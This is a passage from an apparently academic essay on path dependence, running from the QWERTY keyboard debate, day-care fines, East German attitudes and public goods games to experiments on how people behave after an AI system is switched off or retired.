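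The two critics also rejected a popular story that QWERTY won because the only touch typist happened to use it in an 1888 contest. Reason describes a demonstration a few months later in which Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. The critics took such contests as proof that QWERTY had beaten serious competition. But if rival machines were about as fast, speed does not explain why QWERTY beat them, and Arthur's account, in which a small early lead decides between similar designs, becomes more plausible.

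### When a lasting outcome is a market failure

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that economists were using "path dependence" to mean three different things, and that evidence for the mild versions made the severe one seem more credible.

- **First-degree path dependence:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
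- **Second-degree path dependence:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret it, and changing course may now cost too much.
- **Third-degree path dependence:** the outcome is worse than an alternative that people knew about and could feasibly have reached. This includes cases where a switch today would bring more than it cost, but people fail to make it.

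Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, because a failure has to be measured against something people could have done. In a second-degree case, a government planner with the same information would have made the same mistake. If retraining every typist would cost more than the faster typing is worth, staying with QWERTY is efficient, even if Dvorak would have been better in 1873. David had classified QWERTY as third-degree by repeating the claim about the ten-day payback.

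Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that such cases were common. In Arthur's table, if everyone knows the payoffs and expects more than 30 adopters, everyone choosing B is stable, but so is everyone choosing A, since a person who switched to B alone would get 4. People who know the payoffs still can't tell from them what the others will choose.

They also argued that somebody usually has a reason to solve this problem. A company that owned technology B could pay the first few adopters to use it and recover the money from later ones. This works for patented products, and Dvorak held a patent on his keyboard, so its failure is some evidence against its superiority. The remedy is much weaker for conventions, because nobody owns a convention such as a date order. A developer could profit from an assistant that people liked better, but it could not charge them for writing the month first.

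### David's answer

In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), David wrote that the three degrees of path dependence were of limited use to historians and misleading for policy. He replied at greater length in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), where he argued that path dependence and inefficiency are separate questions. History can decide which of several equally efficient outcomes a process reaches. To demonstrate path dependence, a historian needs to show that several stable paths were open and that people ended up on one without choosing it for its long-run effects.

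David also argued that anyone who called QWERTY efficient should have to show it, because economic theory gives no reason to presume that the market picks the best option when each user's choice affects the product's value to others. He found it circular to argue that employers would have switched if Dvorak were better, since this assumes that markets correct such mistakes.

This is a fair reply to anyone who infers QWERTY's quality from its success. But it does not support David's own claim that the industry chose the wrong system, for which his main evidence was the Navy trial. If we start with no presumption in favor of either layout, the trials leave it uncertain which is better, and any difference is probably small.

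David's other objection was that tests on modern keyboards measure only the layout's effect today. Typists used manual machines for decades, and a layout that makes little difference on a computer may have made more difference on those machines. People also spend money working around a bad standard, and a comparison made afterward leaves out that cost.

### Whether QWERTY suited its machine

Later work has undermined the idea that the layout was an accident. Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) examined how the keys connected to the typebars inside an early Remington. The bars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam. With 26 letters and 44 bars, some letters had to sit next to each other, and Kay found that these letters rarely occur together in English.

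Kay counted how often neighbouring letters came up in succession in *A Tale of Two Cities*. With QWERTY on the machine Sholes was building, this happened 158 times, or about once every 860 words. It would have happened 5,099 times with the Dvorak layout and 9,649 times with an alphabetical one, so Dvorak would have been a poor choice for that machine. Kay also argued that the French, German and Italian variants of QWERTY each suited the letter pairs of their own language.

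*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) adds that Sholes and his partner James Densmore kept this principle as a trade secret. Their 1878 patent shows the layout in a drawing but does not claim it. The evidence for secrecy is mostly that about 600 letters and other documents contain only a few minor references to keyboard design. One letter from 1872 shows that Densmore already saw the value of a common standard. He had just learned the new keyboard and thought the change itself made little difference, but wrote that "it is better to have them all alike".

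If anything, identifying a definite purpose for the layout clarifies the claim that QWERTY outlived its cause. That purpose largely disappeared when typewriters with a different mechanism replaced the early Remingtons. Galbraith and Kay estimate that the principle was useful for about 25 years.

They nevertheless deny that QWERTY's survival is a case of path dependence, and argue that it survived because it remained good enough. They note that it makes typists alternate hands on many common letter combinations, which speeds up typing, and that hardly anyone switches even though software now lets people rearrange their keyboards. Their comparison of hand use covers only the ten most common pairs of letters and the five most common triplets, so it can't establish much about the layout as a whole. David would also predict the lack of switching, because people would still have to retrain their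 fingers even though software has removed the cost of changing the machine.

Laboratory evidence gives some support to the sceptics. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose between competing platforms whose value depended on who else joined. The participants settled on the better platform even when the worse one had a head start. Switching took a single decision and no relearning, so the experiment is closer to changing a date order than to changing a keyboard. The results suggest that people may abandon a worse convention if they can easily see that another is better and can keep trying it, although a small laboratory market is easier to coordinate than a country.

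### QWERTY as a precedent for AI models

Both sides of the dispute accept that people kept using QWERTY after the original machine was gone. For AI-seeded conventions, this is useful evidence that hysteresis (an effect outlasting its cause) happens outside formal models. It is weaker evidence that the use of QWERTY was self-enforcing, because people may also have kept it out of habit or because it worked well.

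QWERTY has arguably become less of a convention over time. When offices bought the typewriters and hired the typists, the typewriters' layout and the typists' training had to match. Someone who types on their own laptop today could use any layout without inconveniencing anybody, so they keep using QWERTY mostly because they learned it. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a better example of a standard that depends on matching. *Path Dependence*, an article in EH.Net's encyclopedia of economic history, explains that new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another.

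The day-first date order meets two of David's three conditions. Writers, readers and forms have to use the same order, and it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. But it involves very little of the third, irreversible investment, and rests mainly on people's expectations of each other. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) used such expectations to extend his theory to conventions. He argued that shared experience makes people's expectations consistent, which lets them coordinate without central direction. Expectations can last as long as skills, but they can change much faster if people learn that everyone else is about to switch.

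QWERTY is also a closer precedent for retiring a model than for retraining one, because the jamming typebars disappeared and nothing that replaced them pushed typists towards another layout.

QWERTY is also a single case, so it does not show how often conventions survive. The Ideal keyboard disappeared, and Liebowitz and Margolis list several computing standards that users later abandoned, such as DOS. David himself considered QWERTY unusual and thought most such arrangements are disrupted more often.

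A developer who wanted to show that its model had left people with an inferior convention would need better evidence than David had. For date orders, experimenters with no stake in the result could randomly assign people with no settled habit to use one order and count the dates they misread. They would also have to compare the two orders at equal levels of use. In Arthur's table, B looks much worse than A when nobody uses it and much better when everyone does, so a test of a common practice against a rare one will tend to favour the common one. Switching now would be justified only if the benefit outweighed the disruption, including a period of ambiguous dates.

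Proving that the outcome was avoidable would also require dated records of what the developer knew. Suppose its tests had shown, before most people adopted day-first dates, that the format was causing missed appointments, and the developer could still have changed the default easily. That would be third-degree path dependence. If nobody could have discovered the problem until years later, it would be second-degree, however many appointments people had missed, unless changing the format was still worthwhile by then.

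## What happened to human norms when their original cause was withdrawn

The jamming typebars behind QWERTY disappeared gradually, so nobody can compare typists just before and after the change. Better evidence comes from cases where something pushed people to act differently and then stopped on a known date. None of the four cases below involves AI, and their outcomes range from no reversal to complete reversal within a single laboratory session.

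### A fine for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. The parents' contract did not cover lateness, so a teacher waited with the child. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice of a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was a cheap way to buy a little time. Twelve weeks later, the six centres posted another notice cancelling the fine, without explanation.

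| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (before the fine) | Weeks 5–8 (fine) | Weeks 13–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (after the fine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

At the centres that introduced a fine, which had about 34 children each, late pick-ups rose from roughly one in 20 to one in nine. The gap between these centres and the four without a fine was about 10 late pick-ups a week in the fine's last four weeks and 10.5 in the four weeks after it was removed, so the effect had not faded.

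Four weeks is a short time to wait for a reversal, because people can take longer to lose a habit than to pick it up. Gneezy and Rustichini thought it was long enough, since parents had needed only two or three weeks to double their lateness.

"A Fine Is a Price" offers several explanations for why parents kept coming late after the day-care owner cancelled the fine, but its data cannot decide between them. One is that parents learned from the fine how the owner would respond to lateness. Before the fine, they didn't know what she would do if they came late too often, and she might have refused to keep the child. Once she had introduced a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst she would do, and cancelling it gave them no reason to think otherwise.

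Another explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. Parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they shouldn't abuse. The fine made it a service they could buy, and they went on treating it as one after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini call this "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They concede that this explanation needs three social norms to explain three facts, which is not ideal.

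Only Gneezy and Rustichini's remaining explanation would make lateness something like a convention. A teacher who is already waiting for one child loses almost nothing by waiting for a second, so a parent who expects others to be late has less reason to hurry. Punctuality and lateness could then each persist once most parents expected it, and the fine might have moved parents from one to the other. Researchers could test this by telling some parents how many others had come late and seeing whether those parents then behaved differently, but Gneezy and Rustichini did not.

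### Doubts about the day-care result

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein did not believe the study could have happened as described. In criticism that Econlib quoted in 2005, he reported that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and complained that he could not talk to the teachers.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with some changes Rubinstein suggested, including using managers who agreed to take his calls. It again covered ten centres, four of them without a fine, but this time recorded each family separately. Lateness rose under the fine and rose further in the three weeks after it ended. The families who were late most often at the start increased their lateness the most. This addresses some of the criticism, but the same two researchers ran both studies, and neither study followed parents for more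 than a month after the fine ended.

*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents in January 2013. Late pick-ups at its 32 centres fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected the staff. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and as a last resort the town could exclude a child. Parents there could not conclude that a small fine was the worst that could happen, which may be why lateness fell instead of rising. But the study had no comparison group, so the drop may have had other causes. The town also kept its fine, so the study can't show whether the effect would last after a fine is removed.

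Online survey respondents who imagined themselves as day-care parents also said they would be late less often under a fine, and they returned to their original answers once the fine was gone. This contradicts the Haifa findings that lateness rose under the fine and stayed higher after it was removed, although imagined pick-ups are much weaker evidence than real ones.

### East Germans' views of the state

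Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used the division of Germany as a natural experiment. After reunification in 1990, East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even when the economists allowed for people's financial interests. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under Communism for longer. It was shrinking, and the economists calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

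That now looks optimistic. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, asked people in 1997, 2002 and 2017 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say the state should. The gap narrowed by roughly 4 to 6 points by 2002, but between 2002 and 2017 it narrowed significantly only on unemployment. At that slower pace, the gap over support for the sick would last until about 2115.

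After 2002, East Germans' support for state provision rose on every question except unemployment. Any narrowing of the gap between East and West on the other questions therefore came from West Germans moving towards the East German view.

The views of individual East and West Germans hardly converged after 2002, and most of the remaining change came from younger people replacing older ones. This change was also slow, because parents seem to pass their views on. People born in the 1990s to East German parents still favoured the state more than those with West German parents, wherever they lived.

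Higher unemployment in the East explains part of the gap, and some of it may come from differences between the two regions that existed before the division. But those earlier differences alone would not easily explain why the gap was larger among people who had spent more years under Communism.

These opinions are values, and people gain little by agreeing with their neighbours about who should pay for nursing care. The slow decline of these opinions is therefore poor evidence about conventions, such as the order of day and month in a date. It is more relevant to cases where a model has persuaded people of something.

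### Cooperation that depended on punishment

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reports a much faster reversal. In its game, four players each get 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed pays every player 0.4 tokens, so the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 tokens, but a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything earns 44.

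In one version, players then see what the others contributed and can pay to punish them. Each punishment point cuts the target's earnings from that round by 10%. In groups that stayed together, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received about 6.8 points. That penalty would cut the free rider's 44 tokens to about 14, below the 32 that a fully cooperating player earns.

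Some participants played ten rounds with punishment and then ten without it. When the groups changed every round, contributions averaged around 12 tokens while punishment was possible. They dropped as soon as it was removed and were slightly below 2 by the eighth round without it.

Four groups kept the same members throughout and had become much more cooperative. They contributed an average of 18.1 tokens in their last round with punishment, but only 3.6 ten rounds later. In one of these groups, all four players had been contributing everything, so unanimity was not enough to protect cooperation.

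Participants who played the two versions in the opposite order provide a baseline. Six fixed groups that had not yet experienced punishment ended their first ten rounds at about 3.0 tokens, close to the 3.6 of the groups that had. Punishment greatly changed behaviour while it was available, but almost none of that change remained ten rounds after it was removed.

This is what one would expect of a norm that depends on sanctions. Even if everyone else contributes everything, a player gains 12 tokens by contributing nothing, whereas a driver gains nothing by being the only one to switch sides of the road.

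Fehr and Gächter nevertheless argue that many people are willing to contribute as long as others do. But some players are purely selfish. Without punishment, cooperative players can respond to them only by contributing less, which gives other cooperative players a reason to do the same. This resembles the reverse bandwagon in Granovetter's crowds. A wish to match other people can therefore speed up a collapse when some members do better by defecting.

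### Habits that carried into a different game

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand found that incentives can keep affecting behaviour, at least briefly, after they are removed. They had 96 people play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In half the sessions, the rules favoured cooperation. After each round, players had a 7 in 8 chance of playing again with the same partner, so a player who defected could expect to suffer for it later. In the other sessions, the chance was 1 in 8 and defecting against a cooperator paid more.

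After about 50 rounds, everyone moved on to anonymous games that they played only once. In one, a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger, who has no say. People from the cooperative sessions gave 22.7% on average, compared with 9.5% for the others. In an online version with 237 people, the figures were 27.4% and 16.5%. The recipients in that version had not taken part in the earlier games, so people were probably not simply rewarding or punishing those they had just played with.

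The effect was concentrated among people who missed at least one question on a short test of questions with tempting wrong answers. Peysakhovich and Rand take this as a sign that the early rounds had changed people's intuitive responses, which more reflective players could override.

Each group had experienced one of the two sets of rules, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from learning to cooperate and how much from learning to defect. The researchers also measured everything in the same session.

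Feedback may explain why generosity persisted in Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment while cooperation collapsed in Fehr and Gächter's. Fehr and Gächter's players played ten rounds and could see from the results that others were contributing less. Peysakhovich and Rand's players made one-off decisions with no feedback between them, so they had little reason to reconsider their habit. Their generosity might have disappeared just as quickly if they had kept playing and seen others take advantage of it.

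### Why some effects lasted longer than others

In both Haifa and the public goods games, people ended up doing what suited them individually, though the two results look like opposites. Arriving on time takes some effort, just as contributing means giving up tokens. The fine seems to have removed whatever was keeping parents on time, and cancelling it did not bring that back. In Fehr and Gächter's games, punishment was what kept people contributing, so they stopped when the punishment ended.

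The direction of a model's influence may matter in the same way. People who stopped proofreading their letters because of an assistant might not start again after it was retired, but people who proofread more because it reminded them would probably go back to proofreading less. Neither habit would be a convention, since proofreading is useful whether or not anyone else does it.

Date orders are different because each is about equally convenient when everyone else uses it. None of the four cases is clearly like this, although lateness might be if parents were responding to one another. The cases therefore support the claim about sanction-dependent norms much better than the claim about self-enforcing ones. Fehr and Gächter show that a norm can collapse when punishment ends, but none of the cases shows as clearly that a norm survived because people gained by matching each other.

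The Haifa fines also suggest that people may keep what they learned from an intervention after it ends. An AI model could have this kind of effect without imposing penalties. Suppose people considered machine-written condolence letters insulting, but then received many of them and noticed that nobody complained. Retiring the model would not make them forget that such letters had become acceptable.

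In other respects, none of these pushes worked much like an AI model, which usually influences people through examples and suggestions.

- **Fehr and Gächter's games** are the furthest from this. They are mainly relevant where someone else enforces the model's choices, such as an employer who rejects documents that the assistant has marked as wrong.
- **The Haifa fine** worked through money, but its lasting effect probably came from what parents inferred from it, and people can draw similar inferences from what a model writes.
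- **East Germany** is closer in the breadth of the influence, which reached most parts of life. But it lasted for 45 years and had the power of a state behind it.
- **Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment** resembles the repetition involved in using an assistant every day. Their players learned from what paid, however, while someone who accepts a suggested sentence may never find out whether another would have worked better.

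The cases also differ in whether new people replaced the old ones. The laboratory experiments kept the same participants, and the Haifa study ended in June 1998, before it could follow families who enrolled later and had never seen either notice. If those families had come on time, the fine would have affected only the parents who experienced it. If they had soon become as late as everyone else, they would probably have been copying the other parents. In Germany, younger generations gradually weakened the old difference, despite what they learned from their parents. New generations would not weaken a date convention in the same way, because a child who had never used the assistant would still have to learn the order that everyone else writes.

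## What people did after an AI system was switched off

Several research groups have run experiments in which a machine advised people, did part of their task or chose what they saw, and then stopped.

People often kept behaving differently after the system was switched off, but not always for the same reason. The effect could have lasted through individual habits, teaching, surroundings that the system had altered, or people's expectations of each other, which matter most for conventions.

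### Expectations: drivers who never took turns

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) reports an experiment in which pairs of people drove small robot cars towards each other on a single-lane road. The players drove from home, watching through a camera on their own car. They played ten rounds with the same partner. Each player could earn up to $1.50 a round, but earned less the longer they took to reach the far end, and nothing if the cars crashed. Pulling off the road avoided a collision but cut the car's speed by 75%.

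This is a game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to give way. Suppose that driving straight through is worth 10 points and that a driver who pulls over loses 4 of those points because of the delay. The table shows one driver's payoff with these numbers.

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver pulls over |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, manual car | 0 (crash) | 10 |
| Go straight, car with autosteering | 7 | 10 |
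| Pull over | 6 | 6 |

In manual cars, the best reply is always to do the opposite of the other driver. Partners who meet repeatedly can share the benefit by taking turns, which earns each an average of 8 points a round, compared with 6 if both always pull over. Turn-taking works much like a convention, because a driver is happy to give way in the rounds when the other expects to go straight.

Autosteering swerves both cars at the last moment if neither driver has pulled over. In the example, a driver loses 3 points when this happens, slightly fewer than by pulling over manually. Each driver therefore does better by going straight whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to work out what the other is planning.

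The experiment had 15 pairs in each condition. Pairs in manual cars took turns in 5.3% of rounds, or 24.7% if they could send each other two ready-made messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Pairs with autosteering never took turns, even when they had the messages. They drove faster and rarely communicated.

Pairs with autosteering and messages earned about 65 cents per player per round, compared with 56 cents for manual pairs with messages. Players with autosteering even earned more than the manual drivers who took turns.

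The payoffs do not explain everything, however. In another condition, the cars also braked automatically, and automatic swerving cost more than pulling over by hand, so pairs could earn the most by taking turns. They still did so in only 5.3% of rounds, with or without messages. Pairs who had messages and automatic braking but not automatic swerving took turns in 32% of rounds. Shirado and colleagues suggest that automatic swerving also stopped people from seeing the road as a shared problem.

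The on–off test used 30 more pairs, all able to send messages. Half drove manually for five rounds and then got autosteering, while the other half did the reverse. The researchers told both players about the change before the sixth round. When autosteering was switched on, people adapted at once. They drove faster, swerved later, sent fewer messages, and gave way to each other much less often. When it was switched off, their behaviour did not measurably change back, including how often one driver gave way (P = 0.826).

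The result suggests, though only weakly, that the behaviour continued after autosteering ended, even though autosteering was part of the situation it depended on, like the telephone cutoffs in Lewis's hometown. With only 75 rounds (fifteen pairs playing five each), a modest recovery could easily go unnoticed. Shirado and colleagues also compared these pairs with an estimate of how they would have behaved with autosteering still on. To measure reversal, they would need to compare them with pairs who had never had it.

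These pairs had not lost a convention either, because they began with autosteering and had never formed turn-taking. They had only five rounds to build it. Shirado and colleagues found no sign that players in the main experiment changed gradually over their ten rounds, which is some evidence against the idea that these pairs just needed more time. A better test would let pairs establish turn-taking, then add autosteering, then remove it.

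It is also uncertain whether expectations were responsible. Drivers with autosteering may have got used to seeing the other car come straight at them. In the example, once autosteering is off, a driver who thinks the other is more than 40% likely to go straight does better by pulling over. If both drivers think so, both pull over instead of taking turns.

But that pattern would not be self-enforcing. When both drivers pull over, each could have earned 10 points instead of 6 by staying on the road. Their expectations are wrong, and they should notice this after a few rounds, whereas other people's behaviour keeps confirming the expectations behind a date order. Experimenters could test whether expectations held the drivers back by giving them new partners and telling some drivers that their new partner had always driven manually.

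### Surroundings: the accounts people kept following

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,965 American users of the social network X for about seven weeks in summer 2023. X offered two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts and changed the order.

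The researchers randomly assigned each person to the chronological or the algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it. This created two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed switched it off. The table shows the differences between those who switched and those who stayed, in percentage points.

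| Outcome | Switched the algorithm on | Switched the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. Neither switch measurably changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

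The evidence that switching off had no effect is stronger here than in the driving experiment because the sample was far larger. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching off moved them 0.017 in the same direction. The margin of error is small enough to rule out a reversal close to 0.12.

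Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organizations, and people who switched it on began following more conservative activists. When people switched it off, they kept following the same accounts. Unfollowing takes effort, and nothing prompted them to do it.

Those accounts continue to affect what people see. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The chronological feed still reflects choices users made under the algorithm, so it isn't a neutral replacement. An assistant that copied the order in which its users write dates would have a similar effect.

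The main weakness of this explanation is that the two experiments involved different people, so no participant switched the algorithm on for the study and then off again. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, since the algorithm was the default. On average, they were slightly older and better educated than people on the algorithmic feed, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured. Switching the algorithm off would also have had no effect if it had never influenced the people who were already using it.

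Some evidence from other platforms fits the explanation about accounts. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Gauthier and colleagues discuss, also replaced an algorithmic feed with a chronological one and found no effect on political attitudes. But when researchers had people stop using Facebook in 2018, political polarization fell. Leaving the platform removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm. The two experiments took place in different years and measured different outcomes, so the comparison is only suggestive. A more direct test would be to switch off the algorithm and restore some users' old lists of accounts.

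These political opinions, like East Germans' views of the state, are not conventions, and the researchers did not test whether anyone was trying to match their friends. The study is still relevant because altered surroundings can maintain almost any practice, including a convention. If the assistant had filled an office's shared folders with templates that put the day first in dates, the staff might keep using that order even if none of them cared what the others did. In that case, replacing the templates would be enough to change the habit.

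### Habit: errors that people took over from a machine

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave people an easy visual task and presented it as medical diagnosis. Each picture showed a tissue sample of dark and light cells, and participants judged which colour was more common. Some also saw a recommendation from a fictitious AI. The recommendation was correct for every type of sample except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, for which it was always wrong.

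The AI stopped giving recommendations after 40 or 60 pictures, depending on the experiment. Vicente and Matute then counted how often people still made its error. They later repeated the procedure in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), where only some participants received a warning. The table shows the error rate on the type of sample that the AI got wrong, for participants who received no warning.

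| Experiment | People who used the AI | With the AI | After it stopped | People who had not used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 100 | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 98 | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, first experiment | 59 | 29% | 19% | not tested |
| 2026, second experiment | 98 | about 30% | about 28% | not tested |

The error persisted after the AI was switched off in all four experiments. It fell by about half in one, by a third in another, and hardly at all in the other two. Nothing in the designs clearly explains why the results differed. The same researchers ran all four experiments. Each ended within a single session, so they cannot show whether the error would have lasted until the next day.

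People in the second experiment of 2023 made the error 18% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more than they would have if everyone had made it at that rate. This suggests that many people stopped making the error altogether and a minority went on making it most of the time.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who had relied on the recommendations may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule for sorting the samples. Results from new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells support the second. These samples had no right answer, and the AI had never given advice on them. In the third experiment of their 2023 paper, people who had already used the AI sorted 74% of these samples in the direction of its error, compared with 53% for people who had not yet used it.

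Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this, since about four in five participants in that experiment noticed some and many followed it anyway. Practice did not protect people either. Those who did the task alone first made the error 7% of the time, and their error rate rose to 37% as soon as the AI began advising them.

Warnings helped more. In the first experiment of 2026, telling people that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong cut the error rate from 29% to 13% while they were using it. After the AI stopped, the rates were 19% without the warning and 7% with it, but this difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, Vicente and Matute warned some people generally that AI can be biased, and those people made the error about half as often as the others after the AI stopped. Both warnings came before people started, so neither experiment shows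 whether telling people about an error afterwards would undo the habit.

Scientific American took the 2023 study as a sign that fixing a biased algorithm may come too late, because people have already absorbed the bias. The experiments did not test this, since they removed the AI and never replaced it with a corrected one. A corrected AI would have given the right answer on the samples people were getting wrong. People readily followed bad advice, so they would probably have followed good advice too. For habits like this one, retraining a model may therefore work better than retiring it.

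Like the medical students' mistakes described earlier, this persistent error was not a convention. Vicente and Matute cite a case from medical practice that was not a convention either. Kwong and colleagues reported that a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. The clinicians seemed to have worked out the model's criteria and started using them.

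### Creative work after ChatGPT

People who use the same assistant can pick up the same habit. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *When ChatGPT is gone*, a study of 61 students at a Chinese university. On each of seven days, the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and proposed a new feature for a product. About half used ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. Nobody used it on the first or seventh day, or in a follow-up task on day 30.

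ChatGPT greatly improved the students' scores while they had it. On day 6, their lists of uses scored 39.8 for novelty, compared with 14.8 for the control group. A day later, without ChatGPT, they scored 17.6 compared with 13.0, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Most of their other advantages disappeared as well. The results for day 30 are less clear, because the paper's text reports no difference in novelty but a table shows a significant difference in favour of the former ChatGPT users.

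The students' ideas also became more alike. Liu and colleagues measured this with a language model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, where identical texts score 1.

| Similarity of ideas in the task about everyday objects | Control group | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, before ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, range of daily scores | 0.30–0.48 | 0.45–0.59 |
| Day 7, without ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.36 |
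| Day 30, without ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.39 |

"Creativity reverts and homogeneity persists" makes the lasting homogeneity sound stronger than it is. The gap between the groups averaged about 0.13 during the five days with ChatGPT, then was 0.03 on day 7 and 0.06 on day 30. These differences are small, given that the control group's score moved by as much as 0.18 from day to day, presumably because the objects changed.

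Liu and colleagues report that the remaining gaps were statistically significant. But similarity is measured between pairs of answers, and even 31 students form 465 overlapping pairs. A test that treated those pairs as independent would overstate the certainty of a small gap. The gap was also larger after three weeks than after one day, which is odd because it would shrink if the habit were fading. A larger study with several tasks on each follow-up day would show whether the effect is real.

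If it is, it resembles the private habits that O'Connor describes. The students had no reason to match each other, and they could have become more alike without seeing each other's answers, simply by learning from the same source.

The ChatGPT users did no worse than the control group afterwards, but people in the trials of help with arithmetic and reading mentioned earlier did worse. Nachez reports in *Helped by GPT-5, Then Left to Their Own Devices* that those who had practised with the AI solved 57% of problems once it was gone, compared with 73% for those who had worked alone, and were almost twice as likely to give up. They were not copying anything the AI had done, so an after-effect need not resemble the behaviour of the model that caused it.

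### People who thought they were teaching an AI

People may also change their behaviour to influence a model. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies that used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

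People who believed their answers would train an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even though this cost them money. *Role Reversals*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports that they wanted to teach the AI what was fair. Ho told the magazine that the change had become a habit and continued when no AI was involved.

Correcting the model would not address the cause of this change, because the model had not recommended anything. People had deliberately behaved the way they wanted the model to behave, and then kept doing so. Habit is a reasonable explanation, but thinking about what to teach an AI could also have given people firmer views about fairness, which could last because they would be a change in values.

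Turning down an unfair offer also punishes the person who made it. If people kept doing this with each other, they would strengthen a norm of fair division that depends on punishment. But *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes experiments in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm became less willing to punish an unfair person. Those experiments had no fair algorithm for comparison, so the cause could have been the unfairness or simply dealing with a machine.

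A model might change a norm by changing how many people are willing to enforce it, even if it never states a rule. After the model was retired, the norm would depend partly on how long that willingness lasted.

### Teaching: a strategy that reached people who never saw the machine

The experiments described so far tested people who had used the AI system themselves before it was switched off. To last for generations, a practice must also spread to people who never used the system. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether this happens, using a puzzle and 1,155 participants.

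Players made ten moves through a network of points, and each move won or lost them something. The obvious strategy, taking the best reward at every step, earned at most 2,000 points. A better strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points each to reach a part of the network where every move could earn 400. This earned up to 2,650 points (seven moves at 400, minus 150). People dislike losses and rarely found this route. A program that learned by trial and error found it within minutes.

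Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before, chose one to learn from, and recorded their own solutions for the next generation. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. Every network was new, so players had to learn the strategy rather than memorize a route.

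In the first generation after the machines, 90% of players chose a machine to learn from, and all 15 populations had at least one person using the better strategy. Nine populations kept it in every later generation, and six lost it. Many of the later players understood what they were doing, since between 30% and 50% of each generation described the strategy in their own words.

The 15 populations without machines are an unusually good baseline because only one of their 600 players discovered the strategy alone, and four others learned it from that person. The populations that had started with machines scored about 405 points higher than this baseline in the first generation of learners and 229 points higher in the last, so they lost more than two fifths of their advantage over three more generations. A little of that change came from improvement in the populations without machines, where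 the one discovery happened in the fourth of the five generations.

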